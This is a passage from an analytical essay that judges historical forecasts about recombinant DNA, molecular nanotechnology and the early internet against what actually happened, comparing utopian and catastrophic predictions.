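Sinsheimer also made some of the most specific promises. He thought it "very probable" that bacteria would eventually produce insulin, growth hormone, antibodies and the clotting factor that people with hemophilia lack. He mentioned crops that would take nitrogen from the air, as beans do with the help of bacteria, and so need less fertilizer or none. In 1975, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, looked forward to an almost unlimited supply of human proteins for medicine and worried that fear would deprive people of the benefits.

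The larger hopes concerned hereditary disease and hunger. FAS wrote that about 5 percent of people suffer from one of a few thousand genetic diseases, which engineers might eventually treat. It also wrote that "vast improvements" in farming should be possible in countries at constant risk of famine. It suggested that "solving cancer and the genetic diseases of man", and even improving human beings, might follow. Berg thought that isolating genes had brought medicine close to gene therapy, which treats a disease by giving the patient's cells a working gene, but he warned that this step had "many pitfalls and unknowns".

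Five years later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1981) gave a more cautious forecast in *Impacts of Applied Genetics*. It expected genetic engineering to affect hormones, vaccines, antibodies and antibiotics within 10 to 20 years, and named hepatitis and malaria among the diseases for which vaccines might follow. Much of the excitement at the time was about interferon, a protein the body makes to fight viruses. The office did not predict how well interferon would work, but estimated that annual sales would reach tens of billions of dollars if it worked broadly against cancers and viral diseases, and far less if it worked against only one or two viruses.

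The promoters were therefore no more willing than the critics to set a date for their boldest predictions. But they tended to be more specific about what they expected, so it is easier to tell whether they were right.

### The polyoma experiments

Many biologists had changed their minds about the risk before anyone tested it directly. In 1977, Time's *Doomsday* reported chemist John Abelson's observation that five years of recombinant DNA work had not led to one reported infection. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, was so confident that he publicly offered to drink recombinant DNA.

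Laboratories mostly used a strain of E. coli called K-12, which came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s. After half a century in laboratories, the strain could no longer compete in a healthy gut. Specialists in infectious disease agreed almost unanimously that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not make it cause disease, because a bacterium needs many traits working together to infect someone. Members of Berg's committee came to regard their earlier fears as exaggerated.

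Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH then tested the danger that had worried Berg's critics. They chose polyoma, a virus that spreads easily among mice and can cause tumors in young rodents. A tiny dose gives a mouse antibodies that a blood test can detect, so even a rare infection would show up. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria, then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. In 1979 they reported that none of these mice had caught the virus. Some forms of the recombinant DNA could infect mice when purified and injected, but much less effectively than the virus itself.

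Critics objected to the choice of bacteria. According to a column in the environmental magazine Grist, the historian of science Susan Wright found a transcript of a 1976 planning meeting in which participants discussed using bacteria that were more likely to infect the test animals. One participant admitted that this would make more scientific sense, but they worried about the political effect. "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology," one said. The column also says that some test animals developed tumors.

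Cutting a virus's DNA did not always make it safer. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) reported that polyoma DNA cut in a certain region caused more tumors in newborn hamsters than intact DNA did. Putting viral DNA into a newborn hamster bypasses nearly every step in Cavalieri's shellfish scenario, so the result is weak evidence about the danger of an escaped bacterium. Still, Wright's criticism of the main experiment is fair. The experiment supported the view that weakened K-12 was safe, but it could not show that every bacterium would be.

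Some batches of the early polio vaccine had also accidentally exposed people to SV40, the tumor virus in Berg's abandoned experiment. Fredrickson notes that a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many people who had received the vaccine. Later studies have not established that the virus raised their cancer rates.

The NIH made its first major revision to the guidelines in December 1978, before the polyoma results were published, and kept relaxing them every few months. The change therefore owed at least as much to the evidence about K-12 as to the mouse experiments. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, by 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment considered the early fears largely unfounded but still wanted strict controls on work with dangerous microbes.

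### What became of the promises

| Promise | What happened | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin from bacteria | On sale in 1982 | Right |
| Growth hormone from bacteria | American approval in 1985 | Right |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | American approval of a version made in yeast in 1986 | Right |
| Malaria vaccine | World Health Organization recommendation in 2021 | Right, but late |
| Interferon as a broad cancer cure | American approval for a rare leukemia in 1986, and later for a few other cancers and some viral diseases | Failed |
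| Gene therapy for hereditary disease | First European approval in 2012; first American approval for an inherited disease in 2017 | Partly right, and late |
| Cereals that fertilize themselves | None on sale | Failed |

Engineered insulin reached the market soon after bacteria could make it, but it did not become cheap everywhere. In the United States, the list price of one widely used version rose more than tenfold between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. Doctors had been using growth hormone from human corpses, and in 1985 they learned that some of it had infected children with a fatal brain disease. Engineered growth hormone avoided that risk, a benefit few people had predicted.

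Gene therapy took much longer. Doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, treating a girl with an inherited immune deficiency. In 1999 a teenager died after an immune reaction to the virus that carried the new gene. A few years later, several children in other trials developed leukemia because the inserted DNA had switched on a gene that can cause cancer. Cavalieri had described a similar mechanism in 1976, writing that foreign DNA might interfere with the controls on a cell's dormant cancer genes. But these children had received engineered viruses as treatment, and their leukemia was not infectious. Doctors can now use gene therapy to treat several hereditary diseases, including sickle cell disease, at prices that can exceed $2 million per patient. Most of the few thousand hereditary diseases that FAS mentioned still have no gene therapy.

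Cereals that take their own nitrogen from the air have proved harder still to engineer. Bacteria need a whole set of genes to do this, and oxygen destroys the enzyme they use. Since 2019 the American company Pivot Bio has sold maize growers gene-edited bacteria that replace part of the fertilizer, but the maize itself still cannot take nitrogen from the air.

In 2004 the innovation researchers Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin called the biotech revolution a myth. They argued that biotechnology was following the slow, incremental path of earlier technologies, and that governments and investors had expected too much too soon. In 2007 Michael Hopkins, with Nightingale, Martin and others, examined the drug industry in more detail and again found no revolution. Companies were spending far more on research without a matching increase in new drugs.

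Some of the benefits forecast for recombinant DNA did arrive, but late. Engineered antibodies reached cancer patients in the late 1990s, within the period that the Office of Technology Assessment had given, and later became some of the world's best-selling drugs. Laboratories also grow plasmids in E. coli to make the DNA templates for messenger RNA vaccines, which many countries used against Covid-19. The critics of 2004 and 2007 were right about the pace, but gene splicing has since become more important to medicine than a reader of their work might have expected. Delay does not explain the failure of the forecasts for interferon, which researchers tested thoroughly, and the benefits forecast for cereals are still only hoped for.

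### Whether the precautions prevented a disaster

Ordinary experiments with the K-12 strain of E. coli were probably never hazardous. The best evidence is what happened after governments relaxed the rules. If strict containment had been preventing epidemics, infections should have appeared once researchers moved the same experiments to ordinary laboratories. Researchers have since done this work on an enormous scale, and none of it has caused a known epidemic. Even in 1976 the precautions were not universal. FAS reported that the Soviet Union had no limits on the research, although Soviet laboratories probably did much less of it. Cavalieri had complained that "any high school student" could make recombinant DNA, and school classes now use commercial kits to put a jellyfish gene into E. coli.

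The same argument does not cover the experiments that the guidelines banned or restricted most tightly. Governments have kept controls on work with dangerous microbes, so nobody has seen what would happen without them, and the label "possibly averted" fits this part of the forecast. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice added one gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. A single gene can therefore make an existing pathogen much more dangerous, although it could not turn K-12 into a pathogen.

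FAS had been more worried about deliberate misuse, and feared that biological weapons might soon rival nuclear ones. In February 1976 the editor of the Soviet newspaper Pravda called for strict observance of the treaty that bans biological weapons. By then the Soviet Union was secretly organizing a large weapons program, in which scientists used genetic methods to make germs resistant to antibiotics. FAS was right that states would try to engineer germs as weapons, but nobody is known to have used one to kill large numbers of people.

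In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science about mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror-image molecules. Molecules such as proteins can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria work partly by recognizing the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The scientists thought it would be at least a decade before anyone could build one, and recommended against doing so. Researchers discussed the warning in February 2025, when they met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference.

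The warning about mirror bacteria differs from those of Chargaff and Cavalieri, so it does not show that they were right but early. The critics of the 1970s feared that common laboratory bacteria would become dangerous after gaining a few genes, and half a century of experiments has shown otherwise. The newer warning concerns an organism that would have to be built from scratch, and it gives a specific reason why the body's defenses might not work. It is also conditional and does not predict that anyone will build one. If a mirror bacterium did cause a catastrophe, Sinsheimer's belief that some releases are irreversible would look wise, but the epidemic of laboratory cancer that Chargaff feared would still not have happened.

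### The verdict and the shared premise

On the strict reading, the main pair is undated, because Chargaff set no deadline for his cancer epidemic and nobody set one for the end of hereditary disease. On the lenient reading, the catastrophic forecast failed and the utopian one was partly right. The promoters were right about hormones and some vaccines, but their larger hopes, which would have removed a basic human limit, have not yet been fulfilled. Both forecasts failed if judged by 2001, the end of the longest period in the 1981 report, but neither side had agreed to that date.

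Both camps assumed that engineered organisms would be easy to make and powerful once made. FAS recognized part of this assumption in 1976, when it noted that bacteria had so far copied the genes of higher organisms without using them to make anything. If that never changed, much of the promise would disappear, along with some of the danger. But in 1977, according to the 1981 report's chapter *The Pharmaceutical Industry*, researchers at the California company Genentech inserted a synthetic gene into E. coli, and the bacteria made somatostatin, a human brain hormone.

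Splicing DNA was as easy as both optimists and alarmists believed, but making an altered organism do something complicated outside the laboratory was much harder. Splicing was enough for insulin, because a bacterium in a tank has only to make one protein while people feed it and protect it from competitors. An epidemic would have required weakened bacteria to thrive in the gut and pass working cancer genes to human cells. A self-fertilizing cereal needs many foreign genes to work together in a plant, and gene therapy has to reach the right cells without harming the patient.

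Some of the people involved recognized this difficulty in either the hopeful forecasts or the fearful ones, but not in both. Cavalieri reported that plant scientists at a June 1976 meeting had called self-fertilizing crops a difficult and distant goal, and he was right to believe them. But in the same article he feared that a food crop as tough as a weed might wipe out other plants and the animals that fed on them.

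## Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to manufacture objects with machines about the size of large molecules, which would put other molecules together one at a time. It is named after the nanometer, a billionth of a meter, or the width of a few atoms. Its central machine, the assembler, has only ever existed on paper, whereas reactors and spliced genes already existed by the mid-1970s, when people were arguing about where they would lead. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out most of the idea and wrote the best-known statements of both its promise and its danger.

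### How an assembler would work

Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules in a flask and let them collide at random, so the molecules react wherever their properties allow. In a 1981 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Drexler proposed guiding reactions mechanically. A machine would hold a reactive molecule, bring it to a chosen point on the workpiece and let it bond there. Ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, offered a precedent because they join amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. He suggested designing proteins that could serve as parts for simple machines, then using those machines to build tougher ones that would work without water.

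His book *Engines of Creation*, which described the assembler, followed in 1986. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, compares this assembler to an industrial robot that positions molecules instead of car parts. An assembler would itself be made of atoms in definite places, so one with the right instructions and raw materials could build another.

The proposal depends on this copying. Drexler later estimated that molecular machines could perform about a million steps per second. At that speed, one assembler adding one carbon atom per step would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. But Drexler also imagined an assembler that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion assemblers after ten hours, and together they could make the gram in eight or nine days.

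### Abundance and grey goo

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* opens with pairs such as coal and diamonds, or cancer and healthy tissue, which differ mainly in how their atoms are arranged. He reasoned that people who could choose the arrangement could have almost anything. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, summed up the book's promises as manufacturing without pollution, near-immortality, and the colonization of the solar system. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected molecular assemblers to be helping overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

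The danger came from the same doubling. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler described artificial bacteria, tougher than real ones, that could spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo. Drexler believed that assemblers would come whatever anyone decided, and he wanted governments to prepare for them. He warned that the accident could happen but didn't predict that it would.

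Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to a much larger audience in April 2000 with a Wired essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He thought the breakthrough needed to make assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years. He feared deliberate misuse as well as accidents, because knowledge alone might let a small group do what had once required a state and its factories. Joy concluded that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies, including self-replicating machines.

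By 2008, some specialists in catastrophic risk ranked nanotechnology alongside artificial intelligence as a threat. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference to guess how likely various disasters were before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
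|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants therefore thought that weapons nobody knew how to build were five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity. A participant who gave a 25 percent chance of a million deaths from these weapons had to believe there was at least a 25 percent chance that someone would build them by 2100.

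The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most people are. Two leading advocates of molecular manufacturing also spoke there. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers but acknowledged that some might have meant zero, which would make the true medians lower. The answers can't yet count as failed forecasts, because most of the century remains.

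### Arrival dates

Some advocates avoided dates. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, calls the timetable "unpredictable" because it depends on what researchers choose to work on. But in Wired in 1993, according to Elon University's database, Drexler expected trends in miniaturization to produce molecular-sized computer devices around 2015, when "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". A good phone in 2015 could roughly match one of the fastest supercomputers of 1993.

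The most explicit timetable came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small advocacy group that Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded in 2002. In 2003 Phoenix wrote that there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and he thought it might take only ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Treder (2005), in *A Time to Prepare*, wrote that it would likely arrive by 2015 and "almost certainly" by 2020. He also wrote that an automatic factory using molecular manufacturing could build either life-saving medical robots or untraceable weapons of mass destruction.

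| Forecast | What would arrive | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecular-scale computer devices | Around 2015 | Missed |
| Joy, 2000 | The breakthrough to assemblers, "quite likely" | 2020 | Missed |
| Phoenix, 2003 | Molecular manufacturing, with "very little doubt" | 2033 | Open |
| CRN's original timeline | Molecular manufacturing, "almost certainly" | 2020 | Missed |
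| CRN's revised timeline | Molecular manufacturing, "almost certainly" | 2020 to 2025 | Missed |

Treder (2008) explained the revision in *CRN at Five Years Old*. The group had moved its dates back by about five years, about as long as had passed since it first published them, so by its own estimate the technology had come no closer. Treder still found the trend encouraging. He wrote that mainstream scientists had gone from saying "never" to saying perhaps around 2030, and that CRN and its allies had apparently won the argument over feasibility. But he admitted that without urgency the group's other positions might be only "of academic interest", at least for a long time.

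### The trillion-dollar market

While CRN was predicting nanofactories, the American government was promoting a different kind of nanotechnology. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, complained that scientists were using one word for two fields, one that might improve the existing world and another that might remake or destroy it. The first covered any work with very small structures, such as fine particles in sunscreen or coatings on trousers. The New Atlantis (2004) observed that politicians were funding this modest research while imagining Drexler's version.

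Mihail Roco, who had proposed the U.S. National Nanotechnology Initiative, published the most famous economic forecast in 2001 with his colleague William Bainbridge. *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (Roco, 2003) restates their prediction that products in which nanotechnology played "a key role" would be worth more than $1 trillion a year by 2015 and require about two million workers. They based the figure on existing industrial research in the United States, Japan and Western Europe. *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020* (Roco, 2012) puts the market in 2000 at about $30 billion, so it had to grow by about 26 percent a year to reach $1 trillion by 2015.

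The forecast soon circulated in distorted forms. The consulting firm Cientifica quoted its figure as 200 million workers, a hundred times the original number. Cientifica and other firms published even larger totals of their own.

In Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, Michael Berger explained how analysts reached such totals. If a $100 dose of a drug contained ten cents' worth of nanomaterial, Cientifica counted the full $100. Lux Research, another consulting firm, would count the whole price of a Chevrolet if one component contained nanoparticles. Computer chips counted once their features shrank below 100 nanometers, although chipmakers had been shrinking them for decades. Including semiconductors nearly doubled Cientifica's forecast, from $1.5 trillion to $2.95 trillion. None of these market reports covered assemblers.

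The National Science Foundation's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* (2014) announced that the trillion-dollar target had been met two years early. It relied on a Lux study, partly funded by the agency, of revenue from "nano-enabled" products in 2013. BCC Research's *Nanotechnology* (2014) put the market for nanotechnology products that year at $22.9 billion, less than one-fortieth of the Lux figure.

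Roco's forecast arguably came true as stated, since he had always meant the value of whole products, but "a key role" is so vague that nobody could say which products counted. A National Academies committee had conceded in 2006 that the basis for such estimates was "very modest". Later in 2014, the president's science advisers were still asking agencies, in their *Report to the President*, to agree on a common way to measure the field's effects. Roco's forecast also concerned a different technology from Drexler's, so it cannot be paired with the grey goo forecast, and the trillion dollars is no evidence that the utopian forecast was even partly right.

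### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was the best-known critic of the assembler. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with drawing him into the field. But in a 2001 article in Scientific American he argued that assemblers could not work, for two reasons:

- **Fat fingers.** To control a chemical reaction, a machine has to control all the atoms around the point where a bond forms, which would take many manipulators. These would also consist of atoms, so there would not be room for them all.
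- **Sticky fingers.** Atoms would bond to the manipulator that held them, and it often could not let go in the right place.

In 2003 Drexler challenged Richard Smalley in an open letter, and Chemical & Engineering News published their exchange that December. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that gripped single atoms. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes work without such fingers because the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbors, so a machine needs to control only the molecule's position.

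Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but argued that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything that water would destroy, nor could it make steel or silicon crystals. If Drexler meant an enzyme that worked without water, Smalley argued, he was assuming "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that his nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would carry molecules to small, computer-controlled positioning devices, which would prevent most unwanted reactions by holding the molecules apart until the right moment. Chemists could already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without living cells, and he proposed to add control over the molecules' position. He expected engineers to develop the nanofactory in stages, starting with molecular machines that assembled themselves in liquid.

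Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and make them react, but thought they would usually react in the wrong way unless the arm had something very like an enzyme at its tip. He suspected that the list of reactions that would work without one was "very, very short".

Smalley's original objection was the weaker part of his case because it addressed a machine Drexler had not proposed. He also overstated how much enzymes depend on water, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some work in other liquids. But he asked a good question about which reactions would work. Drexler answered it with calculations but could not point to a machine that had built anything useful by positioning molecules, let alone one that had copied itself.

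In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines of this size were possible, and no sign that industry was interested in making them. They were more concerned about the health effects of tiny manufactured particles. Similarly, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann later criticized ethicists for debating machines that might never exist. The US National Research Council was more open to the idea in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 review of the American nanotechnology program. Its committee thought that theorists could calculate what molecular manufacturing might do, but that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of real systems. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

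Both verdicts contradicted CRN's claim at the time that assemblers would almost certainly exist by 2020, though neither proved that assemblers were impossible.

### Drexler's retreat from grey goo

In June 2004 Phoenix and Drexler argued in their paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A desktop nanofactory with its machinery fixed in place could make the parts for another nanofactory when its owner told it to. The number of factories could still double repeatedly, but none could move away and feed on plants. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on the paper, added that the laws of physics still allowed runaway replicators.

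Drexler soon objected to headlines suggesting that he now saw nothing to fear. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" but said advanced nanotechnology still raised serious concerns, especially about weapons that did not copy themselves. Four years later, participants in the Oxford survey seem to have made a similar distinction, rating nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction.

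Drexler's retreat from the grey goo warning revised the catastrophic forecast without testing it, because the machines had not been built. He had found a safer design, but other people could still choose the dangerous one. The weapons that replaced grey goo as the main worry also depended on a breakthrough in molecular manufacturing.

### Building with atoms in 2026

Scientists can now position individual atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. In 2012 a team in Australia made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom at a chosen place in a silicon crystal, and by 2025 related methods had produced small quantum processors. These devices are atomically precise in their most important parts, but they take large, expensive equipment to make and cannot build other objects.

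The protein route has gone further. In 2024 the American biochemist David Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins unlike any in nature. Designing new proteins was the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan. Other researchers fold strands of DNA into shapes with moving parts. Nobody has yet used such parts to build the next stage, a machine that makes tougher machines. In 2025, supporters published what they called the first comprehensive experimental route to a working nanofactory.

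Mainstream nanotechnology has had a mixed record too. Fatty nanoparticles carry the mRNA in mRNA vaccines, and every new phone contains chips with features a few nanometers across. Yet Tiwari and Wang (2025) considered nanotechnology underused in products for the public, which they attributed partly to limited interest from leading technology companies. In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, Harper says it has a low profile because established industries mostly used it to improve existing products, often without mentioning it.

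### If assemblers are merely late

If engineers built an assembler in 2045, CRN's dates would still be wrong, but the lenient reading allows for late arrivals, so both forecasts would be open again. Phoenix's three decades have not run out, and Kurzweil's forecast could be read as extending to the end of the 2020s. The record so far shows that forecasters were wrong about when an assembler would arrive, but it contains no evidence about whether abundance or disaster would have followed.

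Even a working assembler would not be enough to make either forecast come true. Grey goo would require somebody to design a replicator that could find food and energy outdoors and outcompete living things, and then release it. People would need designs, energy and raw materials to end poverty, and factory owners would have to share the output. Treder himself warned that the benefits might not reach everyone unless governments made certain choices.

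The difficulty of the chemistry explains the lack of molecular manufacturing better than American caution does. By 2003 at least 35 countries had their own nanotechnology programs. Drexler's warning that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be like disarming alone gave every rival government a strong reason to try, but none succeeded. Fear of the technology may also have delayed it, which would mean that the catastrophic forecast helped to defeat the utopian one. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which sided with Drexler, maintained that Smalley attacked assemblers because he thought Joy's essay threatened government funding. Drexler told Smalley that a false belief that assemblers were impossible had held back American progress.

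On the strict reading, both forecasts failed, because the factory that was supposed to make the medical robots and the weapons had not been built by the dates CRN considered nearly certain. Drexler's 1986 promises and warnings are undated. On the lenient reading, both have also failed so far, since no smaller version of either the abundance or the catastrophe has occurred. The "possibly averted" label does not apply, because there was no working assembler to restrain. Both forecasts failed because they relied on the same assumption, that engineers would build a general-purpose assembler within a few decades.

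## The early internet

Until the mid-1990s the American government paid for the backbone, the lines that carried much of the internet's long-distance traffic, and most users worked at universities, laboratories or technology companies. In 1995 the government closed its backbone and left the business to private firms. The same year Netscape, which made a popular web browser, offered its shares at $28, and they began trading at $70, according to Elon University.

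The internet, unlike Drexler's assembler, already worked when people began arguing about what it would lead to, and it spread about as fast as its enthusiasts hoped. Its history is therefore a fair test of forecasts about its social effects.

Many early internet forecasts are easy to check. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. A professor and 65 undergraduates gathered them in 2003, starting with 200 "Internet personalities", so well-known people are probably overrepresented. Readers can also pick out the silliest entries. The New Statesman (2016) chose one in which Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, looked forward to his daughter finding a rolled-up color screen in her cereal packet. The database is a reliable record of who said what and when, but it isn't a random sample, so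 it can't show how often internet forecasts failed.

### A world without borders or distance

In February 1996 President Clinton signed a broad telecommunications law that made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. John Perry Barlow, who had co-founded the civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote a manifesto in reply while at the World Economic Forum in Davos (Quartz, *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*, 2016). In the covering email, he complained that the law set a $250,000 penalty for saying "shit" online (Barlow, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration*, 1996).

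John Perry Barlow's manifesto, *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), told governments that people's "virtual selves" were "immune to your sovereignty". It promised a "civilization of the Mind" that Barlow hoped would be more humane and fair than the world governments had made. He gave no date, and much of the text claims a right instead of predicting an event. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in the Communications Decency Act, so Barlow's side won that fight with a government institution's help. Another part of the law, Section 230, protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and American websites have relied on it ever since.

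Nicholas Negroponte, who co-founded the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made larger claims. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, which Elon University excerpts, he wrote that the digital age "cannot be denied or stopped" and could draw people into "greater world harmony", though he conceded that bits cannot feed people. That year he also wrote that "the nation-state may go away". Tutt's *Europe lets kids down, says guru* reported a speech in Brussels in which Negroponte said that a generation raised online would be free from prejudice. These forecasts have no deadline. The only time frame he gave for governments was 50 years, after which he expected them to be "both larger and smaller", and it is hard to think of an outcome that would disprove that.

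Negroponte's forecasts about entertainment are easier to judge. Elon University records that in the book he expected more people to be entertaining themselves on the internet than with the television networks in 2000. Elon University's *More from Nicholas Negroponte* includes another forecast, that by 2005 Americans would spend more time online than watching network television and video-on-demand would have replaced cassette rentals. The 2000 date was clearly too early, and the 2005 date probably was too. Netflix did not begin streaming films until 2007, though video shops have since almost disappeared. The columnist who said in 1995 that video-on-demand would remain a dream was much further off.

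Negroponte's forecast that "copyright law will disintegrate" did worse. Millions of people copied music without paying, but American courts forced the file-sharing service Napster to shut down in 2001, and record companies now collect most of their income from licensed streaming. Nations did not fade either, and in 2013 Negroponte was still calling nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet" (Long Now Foundation, 2013).

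Frances Cairncross, a journalist at The Economist, argued in her 1997 book, *The death of distance*, that the cost of communicating over long distances was collapsing, and she based her forecast on this. According to the publisher's description, geography, borders and time zones were "rapidly becoming irrelevant". In Trust's *Death of distance* reprinted a review that quotes her as calling this "the single most important force shaping society" until 2050. In *The big picture*, Layard (1999) lists some consequences she expected, including more working from home, more small companies, and less inequality between countries but more within them.

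Economists can test part of this with trade figures. Two countries usually trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart, and a "gravity equation" estimates how strongly distance reduces trade. If distance were dying, these estimates should shrink over time. Jacks's *Revisiting the death of distance* describes an analysis by Disdier and Head of more than 1,000 estimates from 78 studies, which showed that the effect of distance had grown since 1950. *On the Conservation of Distance in International Trade* likewise reports no evidence that distance was dying, and reports that it had become more important in about a quarter of industries. Most of these estimates use data from before the Web was widespread, but communication had already been getting cheaper for decades.

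Cairncross's argument works better on the auction site eBay. VoxEU's *There goes gravity* compares similar goods sold online and offline, and distance mattered 65 percent less online. A buyer on eBay can find and judge a distant seller with almost no effort or expense, which removes one reason people trade with their neighbors, although the parcel still has to be shipped.

Her forecast about working from home came true very late. In 2014 fewer than one in 20 American workers worked mainly from home, even though many had fast connections. The pandemic made the practice common in 2020, and since then Americans have worked from home on about a quarter of their paid workdays.

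### The Long Boom

In July 1997 the technology magazine Wired announced "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world" on its cover. In "The Long Boom", the article inside, Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden expected computers, biotechnology and open markets to spread wealth and liberal democracy almost everywhere.

Schwartz and Leyden called this a scenario, which would normally exempt it from scoring. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, objects that such scenarios are predictions with built-in deniability. He is right in this case, because the cover read "we're facing" those 25 years. Leyden also later graded the article against events and declared that its main story had "pretty much played out", so its failures should count too.

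The growth figures come from the 1999 book version. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping out the next 20 year boom* quotes "sustainable growth rates of between 4% and 6%", and according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, the world economy could eventually double every dozen years. Doubling in 12 years requires annual growth of about 6 percent. The Conference Board (2011), a business research group, put average world growth over the previous two decades somewhat above 3 percent, a rate that doubles the economy in a little over 20 years.

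| Forecast in "The Long Boom" | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Videophones catch on | About 2005 | Skype added video calls around the end of 2005 |
| Russia has a solid economy and little reason to turn back | About 2005 | An oil boom, then war and sanctions |
| Electric cars end the age of oil | 2008 | Oil reached a record price |
| Intel makes a chip with a billion transistors | About 2010 | Intel did so in 2005 |
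| People land on Mars | 2020 | Nobody has |
| World growth of 4 to 6 percent a year | To 2020 | Somewhat above 3 percent in the two decades to 2011 |

*The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022) scored many of these forecasts when the 25 years ran out. The forecasts did well on devices and badly on politics, energy and the economy. Among the failures were predictions that Britain would adopt the euro and that China would become more democratic as it grew richer. Economic forecasters were also too optimistic about growth. According to the IMF's *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (2019), forecasts of world growth made ten years ahead were too high in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

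Wired also printed ten "scenario spoilers" that might cut the boom short, including a new cold war between the United States and China, a Russian kleptocracy, soaring energy prices and a pandemic. The list looked so prophetic when it circulated on Twitter in 2021 that Snopes published *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) to confirm it was real. Dunn calls the list spookily accurate and names nine of the ten spoilers, leaving out a dramatic rise in cancer caused by pollution.

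The spoilers deserve less credit than this. They came with no probabilities and little discussion, which makes them scenarios rather than forecasts, and some of any ten familiar kinds of trouble will occur in any 25-year period. The list also omitted mass surveillance and online disinformation, two of the harms people now associate most closely with the internet.

Leyden argues in his defense that all ten spoilers appeared "in some form" but did not stop the boom. He points out that the number of people online grew from 25 million to 4 billion, and that China lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty. Both are enormous changes in the direction he predicted. He also cites the stock market and the value of Apple, which are weak measures of global prosperity and don't measure freedom. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, recorded more countries declining than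 improving in every year from 2006 to 2014.

### Collapse, pornography and loneliness

Metcalfe predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996, partly because he expected most of the 37 million North Americans who had recently tried it to surf for a few hours and then go back to television, according to Elon University. He thought the collapse would accelerate as companies discovered that nobody visited their web pages. Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, replied that the internet was a collection of service providers, any of which might have serious trouble without bringing down the rest, as the AOL outage of August 1996 showed.

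Metcalfe predicted catastrophe for the internet more than for society, and he also made utopian forecasts. When the Pew Internet Project, an American research group, asked him in 2004 about the next decade, he predicted that governments would move toward democracy, people would stop moving to cities, and the internet would replace schools. None of this had happened by 2014, so his utopian forecasts failed as well as his catastrophic one.

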